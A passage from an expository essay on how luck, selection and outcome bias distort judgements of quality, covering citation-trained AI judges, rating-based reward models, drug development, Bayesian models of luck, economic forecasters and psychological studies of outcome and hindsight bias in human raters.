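However, the test pairs were easier to judge than many real choices. In the main test, the winner had at least twice as many citations as the loser and led by at least 32. The 2025 test also required twice as many citations, with a minimum lead of 32 in computer science and physics and 12 in other fields. Accuracy on pairs with closer citation counts is unknown. Results were also weaker in biology, which was absent from the training data, and the larger model's gain there was nine pairs.

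### From citations to good research

Tong and colleagues ran two controlled comparisons to test whether the models had simply learned that papers from famous laboratories on fashionable topics are cited more. The first used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, came out in the same quarter and belonged to the same narrow subject categories. The second used 245 pairs that were close in topic, selected by having another model measure how similar the titles and abstracts were in meaning. Both Qwen3 models still improved, by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

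A feature that both papers share can't help the model choose between them. These results therefore make it unlikely that the professor's fame, the institution, the date or the broad topic explains the whole gain. Other visible features could still explain part of it, because neither comparison matched the papers on abstract length, the boldness of their claims, a catchy name for the method, or the promise of a reusable dataset. Two papers with the same professor may also have different co-authors.

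If researchers regularly cite boldly written papers more than equally sound modest ones, training rewards the model for preferring bold writing, however many pairs it includes.

The model also receives too little of each paper to check whether the work is sound. If two papers had identical abstracts and one rested on a faulty experiment, the model would have no basis for preferring the other. In a worked example, it correctly predicted that a paper on a training algorithm would be cited more than one on generating training data, partly because methods for generating data change quickly. The prediction was sensible, but it would have been the same if the algorithm didn't work.

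The test on peer-review scores is the best evidence that the model learned more than popularity. Reviewers for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, usually score a paper before it has collected many citations, and they can read all of it. The larger model agreed with them on 88.5% of pairs. But the test used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's scores, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident. The two papers in a pair typically differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The result shows that the model can tell papers reviewers loved from papers they disliked, but not that it can rank two respectable ones. The test on online attention adds little evidence about quality because, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, its score measures attention.

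The smaller judge was then used to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. Scientific Thinker writes several follow-up ideas for an existing paper, the judge compares each idea with all the others, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Three strong language models then compared the trained model's ideas with those of the same model before this training. By majority vote, the larger Thinker's ideas won 81.5% of the time.

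The three models were asked which paper would have more citations, the same question the judge was trained on, so they may share its weakness for certain topics or phrasing. Nobody tested the ideas by carrying them out. Training with an ordinary Qwen3 model as the judge, without any citation data, also raised the win rate, to 73.0%. Citation training therefore accounts for about eight and a half points, and most of the remaining improvement came from training against a judge of any kind. The Thinker won an average of 54.2% of comparisons against three leading models, but it lost more often than it won against Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

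### Opinions in place of results

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used raters' scores instead of results. The team collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models each write one idea per request. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2 by how much they liked them, and three language models scored the same ideas. The team trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores and used it to train an idea generator for that rater.

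Nobody had tried the ideas, so a lucky success couldn't influence the ratings. While training the generator, the team also had another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, so that persuasive wording alone wouldn't raise the score. This precaution against visible correlates would have been useful in the citation study.

The reward models learned individual tastes fairly well. On requests held back from training, the model trained on the first researcher's judgments ordered 76.6% of idea pairs as that researcher had. The model trained on the second researcher's judgments matched the first researcher on 74.7% of pairs, so the two people had much in common. The model trained on scores from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the first researcher on only 54.4% of pairs and the second on 45.8%. Whose opinions a developer collects clearly matters, and a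 language model's may be a poor substitute for a researcher's.

The evidence that the generated ideas pleased the researchers is weaker. One researcher preferred their own generator's idea to one from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. A researcher with no real preference would reach 19 or more by chance about 10% of the time, and 17 or more nearly 30% of the time.

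Citations combine the reactions of many researchers who had time to try an idea, but they also reflect fashion. A personal rating will be wrong if the researcher likes ideas that don't work, though it avoids the luck of what happens later. Gu and colleagues use ratings to match a researcher's preferences rather than to define a good idea. A trainer who wants evaluators to recognise quality would need some check from outside the rater's own taste, most obviously how the ideas turned out.

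### Success and failure in drug development

None of this settles whether people learn more from successes or from failures. Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, compared the two in biotech. They followed 1,749 biological drugs that had entered human trials and that companies either launched or abandoned between 2000 and early 2015. Only 15% reached the market. The main analysis, which covered 79 organisations, tested whether a project was less likely to fail when its developer had more past successes or more past failures. It adjusted for stable differences between organisations and for the difficulty of the disease area, among other things.

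Experience of success helped organisations more than experience of failure. A one-standard-deviation increase in an organisation's experience of success lowered its predicted chance of failure from 94% to 89%. The same increase in experience of late-stage failure, the most expensive kind, lowered it from 95% to 93%. Failures in the early and middle stages of testing made no detectable difference.

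Rivals' successes in the same disease area were also associated with fewer failures, and once the researchers included them, the effect of an organisation's own successes was no longer statistically significant. Rivals' late failures were associated with more failures, which is the opposite of what the article's opening example suggests. In that example, Pfizer abandoned the heart drug torcetrapib in 2006 after spending $800 million, and competitors such as Merck improved their own programmes as a result.

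An earlier study of rocket launches found that organisations learned more from failure than from success. Garzón-Vico and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because most launches succeed while most drugs fail, and organisations notice what is rare. The example of the update plans also suggests a statistical reason, which is that a rare outcome is more informative than a common one. Successes would therefore be the more informative training examples for problems that a model rarely solves, and failures for tasks that it nearly always gets right.

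The drug study supports that advice only indirectly. It measured how well companies developed drugs, not how well anyone judged them, and a company that has recently succeeded may have improved for other reasons. All 79 companies in the main analysis also had failures to learn from, because it excluded organisations whose projects had all succeeded or all failed.

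## How much a success reveals when luck and selection are at work

Critics and defenders of learning from success agree that a good result reflects both quality and luck. The simplest way to work out how much of each is to add them:

result = quality + luck.

Luck here means everything other than quality that affects a result. For a program, it includes which inputs the user happened to type, and for a research paper, whether the topic came into fashion. If success means a high grade, luck includes the grader's mood. Suppose that quality varies between answers along a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s, that luck follows another bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation t, and that good answers are no luckier than bad ones.

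### From a result back to quality

An evaluator sees only the result, r. If the quality was q, luck must have supplied the remaining r − q. Bayes' rule weights each possible q by how common that quality is and how common that much luck is, so its probability is proportional to

exp(−q² / 2s²) × exp(−(r − q)² / 2t²).

As a function of q this is another bell curve, and its peak is also its mean. The peak lies where q²/s² + (r − q)²/t² is smallest, which happens when q/s² = (r − q)/t². Solving for q gives

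expected quality = r × s² / (s² + t²).

The fraction of a result to believe is the share of the variance in results that comes from quality. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagines an official who runs trials of 2,000 health programmes whose quality has a standard deviation of 1. If luck in the trials also has a standard deviation of 1, the official should believe half of every result, so a programme that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. If luck has a standard deviation of 3, the official should believe only a tenth of every result.

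Most of the programmes that score 2 in a single trial are more ordinary ones that had good luck, because ordinary programmes are more common. This is true even though the trials are unbiased, meaning that a programme with a quality of 2 would score 2 on average if the official tested it many times.

Suppose a trainer chooses exemplars from a large set of answers, where quality has a standard deviation of 1 and luck has one of 2. Quality then accounts for 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, of the variance in results. If the trainer keeps the top 1% of results, they average about 5.96 above the mean, of which about 1.19 is quality and 4.77 is luck. Since quality also varies among answers with the same result, about one exemplar in ten is of below-average quality.

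Even so, the average exemplar is better than about 88% of all answers, so the defenders are right that results carry information. But if the trainer could have picked the top 1% by quality, average quality would have been 2.67. Selecting more strictly by results closes little of that gap. Keeping only the top 0.1% of results raises average quality to about 1.51, while average luck rises to about 6.02.

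Repeating the test helps much more. If luck is independent each time, averaging four results halves its standard deviation to 1, and the trainer can treat half of the average as real instead of a fifth. With sixteen results, the fraction is four fifths.

The fraction also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. As Liu and De Rond explain, selection removes weak competitors and so narrows the differences in skill, but it doesn't reduce luck. The organisational theorist James March made this argument about careers in 1977. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) reports that the Wisconsin school superintendents March studied had much the same chances of promotion or dismissal, whoever they were. Suppose better models make the trainer's answers more alike, so that the standard deviation of quality falls from 1 to 0.5. The trainer should then believe only about 6% of a result,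 and a ranking by a single result will depend more on luck.

### Bold successes and bold failures

Denrell's argument that survivors make risky strategies look profitable also fits into this model. Suppose a trainer has 10,000 answers in a cautious style and 10,000 in a bold one. Both styles have an average result of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for cautious answers and 2 for bold ones. The trainer counts a result above 3 as a success. Rounded to whole answers, the expected numbers are:

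| Result | Cautious answers | Bold answers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 13 | 668 |
| Between −3 and 3 | 9,973 | 8,664 |
| Below −3 | 13 | 668 |

About 98% of the successes are bold, and so are about 98% of the worst failures. A rater who studies only the successes will probably conclude that bold answers are better.

Telling the rater the base rate wouldn't fix this. Bold answers make up 98% of the successes but only half of the whole set, so boldness does predict a result above 3. It predicts a result below −3 just as strongly, but those results don't appear in a set of successes.

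Bold answers could even be worse on average and still make up most of the training set. If their average result were −1 instead of 0, they would still account for about 94% of the results above 3. Liu and Tsay describe a 1991 model by March in which, as the number of competing firms grows towards infinity, the winner is likely to be the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average.

Whether the rater has learned something harmful depends on how the answers are used. A team that generates a thousand research ideas, spends little time or money testing them all and keeps the best one has good reason to want bold ideas, because the failures do it little harm. But a user who acts on a single answer suffers the full consequences if that answer fails.

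### When the best results come from weaker sources

In the first example, a higher result always meant higher expected quality, even if the gain was small. This may not hold when luck affects some sources more than others.

Suppose a trainer collects advice from two equally large groups of advisers. The reliable group has an ability of 1, meaning that its results average 1, and its luck has a standard deviation of 1. The unreliable group has an ability of 0 and luck with a standard deviation of 3. Nobody has recorded which adviser belongs to which group. The chance that a result of r came from a reliable adviser is

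A / (A + B), where A = exp(−(r − 1)² / 2) and B = (1/3) exp(−r² / 18).

Because the two abilities are 1 and 0, this chance is also the expected ability of whoever produced the result.

| Result | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected ability | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.004 |

A reliable adviser needs luck four standard deviations above the mean to reach 5, which almost never happens, while an unreliable adviser needs luck only one and two-thirds standard deviations above it. A trainer who wants examples of skilled advice should therefore prefer results of 1 or 2 to results of 5.

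Expected quality can fall as scores rise even when the unreliable sources are no worse than the reliable ones. Later in Neyman's story, all the health programmes come from the same distribution of quality, but half the trials have luck of 1 and half have luck of 3, and nobody can tell which are which. By Neyman's formula, expected quality peaks at about 0.64 for a score of 2.5 and falls to about 0.52 for a score near 4.5 before rising again. In a more realistic version, the amount of luck varies continuously from trial to trial, with no upper limit. Expected quality then peaks at 0.57 for a score of about 2.8 and never recovers, because above that point a higher score is mostly evidence of a less reliable trial.

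In 2012, Denrell and Liu explored a version of this in which one success makes the next more likely. The Doctor Will See You Now, a website that covered the work, describes a game of 50 rounds with five million simulated players. Each player has a level of skill and a level of dependence, which sets how strongly the result of one round affects the next. Average skill was highest among players who won about 40 rounds, and it fell as the number of wins rose beyond that.

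A perfect record can be far better evidence of dependence between rounds than of skill. Suppose a very skilled player has a 90% chance of winning each of 50 rounds, regardless of earlier results. This player averages 45 wins but wins all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. A second, less skilled player has a 50% chance of winning the first round. Each later round has a 98% chance of repeating the previous result, and otherwise the player again has a 50% chance of winning. After a win, the second player therefore has a 99% chance of winning the next round. This player wins all 50 rounds about 31% of the time and loses all 50 just as often.

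A record of 50 losses likewise suggests strong dependence and is weak evidence about skill. *Inference from extreme failure in organizations*, by Maslach, Liu and Denrell, concludes that reacting swiftly to an extreme failure can be a mistake. The most disastrous answers may therefore be poor examples of bad work, for much the same reason that the most spectacular ones may be poor examples of good work.

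Liu and Tsay report some evidence from outside a simulation, an analysis of 8,297 pop music acts that appeared in the American Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 did no better than about 40th to 45th, on average, with their next single. The acts with the best predicted follow-up had peaked between 22nd and 30th. Ordinary regression to the mean can't explain this, because it would move the top acts closer to the average but not below acts that had charted lower. However, a song's chart position also depends on promotion and timing, so the next single is only a rough measure of talent.

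Liu and Tsay suspect that something similar happens with academic citations, which matters for Tong and colleagues' judge because it was trained on citation counts. In an exploratory survey, they asked management and psychology academics which papers had been influential. Among moderately highly cited papers, more citations sometimes went with fewer votes for impact, especially in management. Their explanation is that a mediocre paper with a famous author or a timely topic can gain early citations that attract more, and so overtake a better paper that had an unlucky start. Unlike in the 2012 game, the dip in quality in this model comes in the middle of the range, and the most cited papers are still among the best. If the dip is real, some training pairs teach the judge to prefer the worse paper. But the survey is weak evidence for the dip, and it didn't cover physics, the source of most of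 the judge's training pairs.

When early luck leads to more success, the path to a result can be more informative than the result itself. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) shows that if a first success makes a second one easy for everybody, someone who fails and then succeeds can have higher expected quality than someone who succeeds twice. A paper that became influential after years of neglect may therefore be a better training example than one that was popular from its first week.

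### Forecasters who called the extreme event

Economic forecasters are a useful test case because they predict the same quantities repeatedly, so a famous success can be compared with the rest of the forecaster's record. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement.

The formula for expected quality helps to explain why. Suppose that surprises in inflation have a standard deviation of 1, and each forecaster sees a signal equal to the coming surprise plus luck, which has a standard deviation of 2. A careful forecaster predicts a fifth of the signal, as the formula recommends, and an impulsive one predicts all of it. When a surprise of 3 is coming, the impulsive forecaster predicts 3 or more half the time. The careful one would need a signal of at least 15 to do so, and practically never gets one.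 Almost everyone who predicts the big surprise is therefore an impulsive forecaster, whose typical error over the long run is 2, compared with about 0.9 for a careful one.

This fits the explanation in NYU Stern's summary of the research, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make such calls. Denrell and Fang found results consistent with their model in two laboratory experiments and in three years of interest rate and inflation predictions from *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. According to an interview with Denrell in Marotta On Money's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), the analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts had the worst record overall.

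The forecaster Sung Won Sohn correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. According to Denrell's article from Warwick Business School, Sohn credited a visit to a Californian clothing maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. One clothing maker is a very noisy signal about a national economy, and a forecaster who relies on such signals will occasionally be right about an outcome that most others miss.

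The field evidence is limited. A critic on Daily Speculations objected that the data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that the study used a measure of accuracy unfamiliar in earlier forecasting research. The short period is the more serious problem. All the forecasters faced the same few shocks, so adding forecasters doesn't add extreme events. Bold predictions might have done better in a more turbulent three years.

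Denrell also says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all", which is too strong as a general rule. In the inflation example, a forecaster with an excellent signal, whose luck had a standard deviation of only 0.5, would rightly predict 80% of the signal's value. When a surprise of 3 was coming, that forecaster would predict 3 or more about 7% of the time. So a bold success may come from excellent information, but it is more likely to come from overreaction unless excellent information is common. A trainer should be similarly wary of an exemplar in which an AI assistant correctly diagnosed a rare fault from one vague symptom.

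### When stricter selection makes things worse

A trainer might hope to remove luck by selecting repeatedly, expecting that no answer can stay lucky forever. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) tested this idea with simulated firms, running each version of the simulation 10,000 times. Each of 50 firms has a skill of either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and its performance is skill plus luck. In every period, the worst-performing 10% leave and new firms replace them, half of them skilled on average.

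In the first version, a firm draws its luck once, when it enters, and keeps it. If luck follows a normal distribution, selection keeps raising the share of skilled firms. If luck comes from a distribution with long tails, in which enormous values are rare but not negligible, the share rises at first, later falls, and ends up close to the 50% it started from, so a firm that has survived 100 periods is less likely to be skilled than one that has survived 20.

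A firm can survive many rounds only with an extreme performance, because the survivors it competes with keep getting stronger. Denrell and colleagues drew luck from a long-tailed distribution, a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, in which luck exceeds 10 about 3% of the time. One extra point of skill barely changes the chance of such a performance, so the performance is weak evidence of skill. The table applies Bayes' rule to a single firm, before any selection.

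| Performance | Chance of high skill, normal luck | Chance of high skill, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 50.5% |

In the second version, firms draw new luck in every period, and selection works even with long tails, because each period is a separate test and a firm can pass most of them with a merely good performance. In a third version, luck accumulates from one period to the next. The share of skilled firms eventually falls in this version too if enough firms leave in each period, as it did in simulations that removed 20% or 35% at a time.

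Someone filtering AI outputs learns more from running a new test than from repeating an old one. If a program has a fault that a set of tests never triggers, it will pass those tests every time, so ten rounds of filtering with them reveal no more than one. New inputs in each round give the fault new chances to appear. Similarly, if an essay scored well because it happened to match one grader's taste, that grader will probably score it well again. A second grader is a better check, though they may share some of the first one's taste.

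The results also depend on whether quality has long tails. Fabien Roger simulated other distributions in a comment on Neyman's post and found that the top results were reliable signs of quality when quality had the fatter tail, but not when luck did. If a few research ideas are a hundred times better than the rest, an enormous success may be good evidence that an idea is one of them. Denrell and colleagues exclude this possibility by allowing skill only two values.

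### Where luck is small and where it is large

Luck matters least when someone can check an answer completely. If a user asks for the prime factors of a large number, anyone can multiply the proposed factors together and test whether each is prime. An answer that passes is correct even if it was a lucky guess, so the result reveals nearly everything about the answer itself. It reveals less about the reasoning, because an invalid method can produce a correct answer, as when someone reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

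When developers test a whole model, they can also reduce the effect of luck by repeating the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise. Averaging many answers reduces the noise that comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, but not the noise that comes from differences between the questions. A model that happens to get favourable questions will look good however many times it answers them. Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of this second kind of noise if the same questions are hard for both.

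Neyman distinguishes noisy measurements from partial ones, which capture some effects exactly and miss others. A set of tests may measure a program's speed almost perfectly but give no information about its security. The formula for discounting luck doesn't apply to what the tests miss, and running them again won't help. The trainer's best guess about the program's security should be the same as it would have been without the tests.

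A successful research bet reveals little about the judgement behind it. Usually a team tries an idea only once, the result takes years, and early attention can attract money and citations that make the idea look better. Forecasts in other fields give some sense of the uncertainty. Liu and De Rond report an average error of about 20% for economic quantities such as inflation, close to 50% for product demand, and 70% for films and records even with the best methods. These errors reflect poor forecasting as well as luck, but they suggest how little people can know when they decide. A trainer collecting examples of good research judgement would do better to choose people with a long run of solid results than someone with one sensational success.

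Open-ended advice poses a different problem because most results don't depend much on it. Suppose good business advice raises a shopkeeper's chance of a profitable year from 50% to 60%. If a trainer thinks a piece of advice is equally likely to be good or useless, one profitable year raises the probability that it was good from 50% to only about 55%.

People often overlook how much success would have happened anyway. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance neglect in performance judgments*, asked 1,387 people in China and the United States to judge practices such as methods for predicting an unborn child's sex, where guessing is right about half the time. Many participants underestimated how often a guess would succeed, and even those who knew the figure often failed to use it. The trainer in the shopkeeper example would need many more than one case. If a hundred similar shops followed the advice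 and sixty had a profitable year, the probability that the advice was good would be only about 88%.

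## Whether people can set aside a known result or a known selection

Trainers could tell evaluators to disregard results that may reflect luck, or disclose that the examples include only successes. Either warning is easy to give, but whether it works depends on whether people can stop what they know from influencing their judgment. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with students, doctors and online participants paid small amounts.

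### One decision, two endings

In the first of their five experiments, Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions, including the bypass operation with its 8% risk of death. The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and the instructions told students to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it. The physician's decision to operate received an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The gap was smaller when the patient made the decision himself, with averages of 1.00 when he lived and 0.75 when he died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

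Every student read both endings, which were far apart in the questionnaire. Reading both made it easier to be consistent, and many students said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of the pairs, rated the success higher in 44% and rated the failure higher in 9%.

The last eight students also said whether they thought results should count. Seven said they should not, and one was unsure. Those seven still rated successes higher on average. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had favoured the successes, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

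The third experiment used gambles because the students might have suspected that a physician knew more than the questionnaire mentioned. A man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. The students knew that a fair roulette wheel would decide the gamble and that he had no other information. On a scale from −30 to 30, their ratings of the choice to gamble averaged 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings also differed when he took the $200, even though the wheel's result didn't affect him. They averaged 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

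In the fifth experiment, 111 students in Baron's class on decision making imagined that a classmate would pick a deck of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red one, so the classmate who lost had made a better decision than the one who won. Yet of the 29 students who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let this person choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

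### A larger test, and what people think they should do

Twenty students are too few to show how large the effect is. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. Before rating, participants had to correctly identify who had made the decision, how risky the operation was and how it had ended. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. They rated the patient's own decision 1.76 and 0.90, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations. Both gaps are larger than in 1988, perhaps partly because nobody had an earlier answer to copy. The study used only one scenario, so it doesn't show how much the effect varies between kinds of decision.

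Most of these people probably weren't trying to set the result aside. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether the result should count, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average answer was about 4.3. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 on average) than after a failure (0.96), a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08, so the effect in this group could be slight or about as large as in everyone else.

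In 1988, seven of eight students rejected the use of results, perhaps because university students take it for granted that a good decision can end badly. Many online workers apparently regard a good result as a proper reason for a high rating, even when they know the odds. This difference matters for anyone who hires raters, because these workers will presumably keep rewarding good results unless the instructions rule it out.

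The 44 people also don't provide a clean test of whether anyone can ignore a result, because they were asked the question after they had given their rating. Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment used the same order. Many of its 29 students admitted that the results had influenced them, and most of those said they hadn't thought much about the matter until the questions at the end. That experiment counted ratings of the decisions only from students who rejected the use of results, and the gap was 2.9 points on the 60-point scale, or about 5% of the scale, compared with 18% in the replication. People who think results are irrelevant may therefore be less biased than others, though the two studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison.

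### Experienced evaluators

Much like AI raters, doctors who supervise trainees go through someone's reasoning, mark it and explain the mark. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors at a Dutch medical centre read six invented cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The trainee makes the same omission in both versions of the case, but the patient recovers in one version and gets worse from a clot in the other. Each supervisor read three cases with good endings and three with bad ones.

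Supervisors gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The lowest passing grade in the Netherlands is 6, so the average grade was a pass after a good outcome and a fail after a bad one.

Some of that gap could be reasonable. The cases left the diagnosis open, and a supervisor who isn't sure how often a clot causes such symptoms learns a little from finding out there was one. But doctors who had practised for almost 20 years on average can't learn much from a single patient, and failing to consider the clot was a mistake in either version.

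Severity also matters among cases that all ended badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient. They made a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Van Sassen and colleagues report that reviewers more often judged the care inadequate when the injury was permanent. These reviewers worked from summaries, so they had some reason to suspect that a severe injury pointed to a mistake the summary left out, a reason the students who judged the bypass operation did not have.

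Neither study included a group that didn't know the ending, so it is unclear whether good endings raised the ratings or bad ones lowered them. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added such a group. They sent 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians, four descriptions of emergency care. Each doctor read each case with a good ending, a bad ending or no ending, assigned at random. The doctors judged whether the care was adequate and estimated how likely a bad result had been.

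| Case | Doctors who called the care adequate (good / no / bad ending) | Average estimated chance of a bad result (good / no / bad ending) |
|---|---|---|
| Headache | no significant difference | 7% / 7% / 8% |
| Abdominal pain | 88% / 84% / 44% | 20% / 15% / 32% |
| Trauma | 43% / 31% / 9% | 32% / 32% / 44% |
| Chest pain | 24% / 8% / 5% | 38% / 49% / 62% |

In the abdominal pain case, most doctors approved of the care when they didn't know the outcome. A good outcome could hardly raise that share, but a bad one almost halved it. Plaum and colleagues had chosen the chest pain case as an example of poor care, and few doctors approved of it when they didn't know the outcome. A bad outcome made little difference, while a good one tripled approval from 8% to 24%. These percentages are imprecise because each version had only about 64 doctors, but they suggest that a known success can make poor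 work look acceptable. For a trainer who teaches from successes, that is more worrying than a known failure making good work look poor.

The effect isn't inevitable, since it didn't clearly appear in the headache case. An earlier American study had also found no clear effect for this case, and by its standard the care was excellent. Plaum and colleagues suggest that results may matter less when the care is excellent. They also point out that the bad result was rare and that the doctors recognised this whichever outcome they had read. One case can't separate these explanations. Experience didn't seem to protect doctors from the effect, since their years of practice made no detectable difference to the ratings.

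### Why written reasons may not reveal the bias

The supervisors in van Sassen's study also wrote down what the trainee had done well and badly, then scored the trainee again. The scores didn't change, but this is weak evidence about whether reflection helps, because few people would revise a mark they had only just given. The comments are more informative. About 97% of the points in them concerned the trainee's process rather than the patient's outcome, so a reader would have thought the supervisors were judging the reasoning, as they should. Yet a bad outcome raised the average number of criticisms from 1.80 to 2.35 per case, while the number of positive points barely changed.

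The 97% is partly due to how the researchers sorted the comments. They counted any point that didn't refer to the result as being about process, so even a vague "good job" could qualify. But the increase in criticism doesn't depend on that choice.

Suppose a patient does badly and a supervisor writes that the trainee should have considered a clot. The criticism would be just as accurate if the patient had recovered, but the comment doesn't show whether the supervisor would still have made it. Knowing the result can influence a judgment by drawing attention to certain faults, even if all of them are real. Someone who audits the comments one at a time will find specific, sensible criticism. The bias becomes visible only when several evaluators judge the same work after being told different results, and those told of a failure find more wrong with it.

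Baron and Hershey tested this explanation in their second experiment by asking 41 students how important they found various arguments for and against each decision. When the outcome was good, students gave more weight to the arguments in favour, but only when a physician had decided on surgery. The pattern didn't appear for patients' decisions or for decisions about diagnostic tests, and Baron and Hershey couldn't explain why. Shifting attention therefore explains at most part of the bias.

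*A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in group discussions among British doctors. The groups received a psychiatric case and learned the ending halfway through the discussion. Doctors who learned that the patient had killed someone began to stress passages about risk to others that they had earlier passed over, but they didn't change their preferred treatment plan. With only ten participants so far, the study illustrates how a result can affect a discussion but can't show how often it does.

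People may also leave the result out of their explanations even when they think it is a good reason for a rating. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants to explain their ratings of the bypass decision. Only 116 of 705 explanations were classified as based on the result, although most participants later said that the result should count. A developer who searches raters' explanations for mentions of the result would miss most of its influence.

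### Trying to forget what happened

In three of the four emergency cases, doctors thought a bad result had been more likely when they knew it had happened. The classic experiments on this hindsight bias date from 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. They include a direct test of whether people can ignore a result when told to.

Fischhoff asked students in Israel to read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate the chances of four possible results. He didn't tell some students what had happened. He told the others that one of the four results had occurred, which was false for most of them because he gave each possible result to a different group. In one version, students who knew no result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that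 the British had won said the chance had been 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, students who read that a result had occurred rated it as more likely than students who knew no result did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The result also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

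In a second experiment, 80 other students learned a result and then had to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. The reported result still gained 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how people who didn't know the result would have answered, and the reported result gained 8.7 points. Neither gain was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points. Asking people to ignore the result removed only about 15% of its effect, or perhaps none.

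Learning the result may have given students a good reason to revise their view of such wars, but in the second experiment they had to say what they would have believed without it. Students who knew a result usually erred toward it, even though they had been trying to ignore it.

The size of hindsight bias is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The catalogue records the other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures, and the 2025 team concluded that the original result has low replicability. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found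 an effect of 0.40.

The estimates of 0.40 and 0.60 come from a single team, and the two failures would probably lower any average. But the emergency doctors show the same pattern in three cases out of four, in a different country and with material from their own profession. Hindsight bias is probably real, but it may be smaller than the best-known experiments suggest, and it doesn't appear in every sample.

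### Knowing that someone picked the examples

Disregarding a selection might be easier than disregarding a result, because people only have to accept that a few hand-picked cases prove very little, rather than imagine not knowing the result. Lifchits and colleagues tested this with start-ups that had become worth more than a billion dollars.

One group saw five such companies, each with the name of a founder who had graduated from college. A second group saw the same companies, each with the name of a founder who had dropped out. Each company had at least one founder of each kind. At Spotify, for example, Martin Lorentzon had graduated and Daniel Ek had not. A third group saw no examples. Everyone then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to have founded a billion-dollar company, and could win a dollar if the founder they chose had done so.

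Lifchits and colleagues made the selection explicit. Participants read that there were also many successful founders of the kind not shown, and they answered questions to confirm they understood how one-sided the examples were and that the founders in the bet would come from a representative database. The main analysis excluded everyone who got any of these questions wrong, which reduced the sample from 1,650 people to 1,317.

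Among those who remained, 87% of the people who had seen graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of those who had seen no examples and 32% of those who had seen dropouts. All of them knew that someone had picked the examples to fit a story, so the examples were no reason to bet differently, and the three figures should have been about the same.

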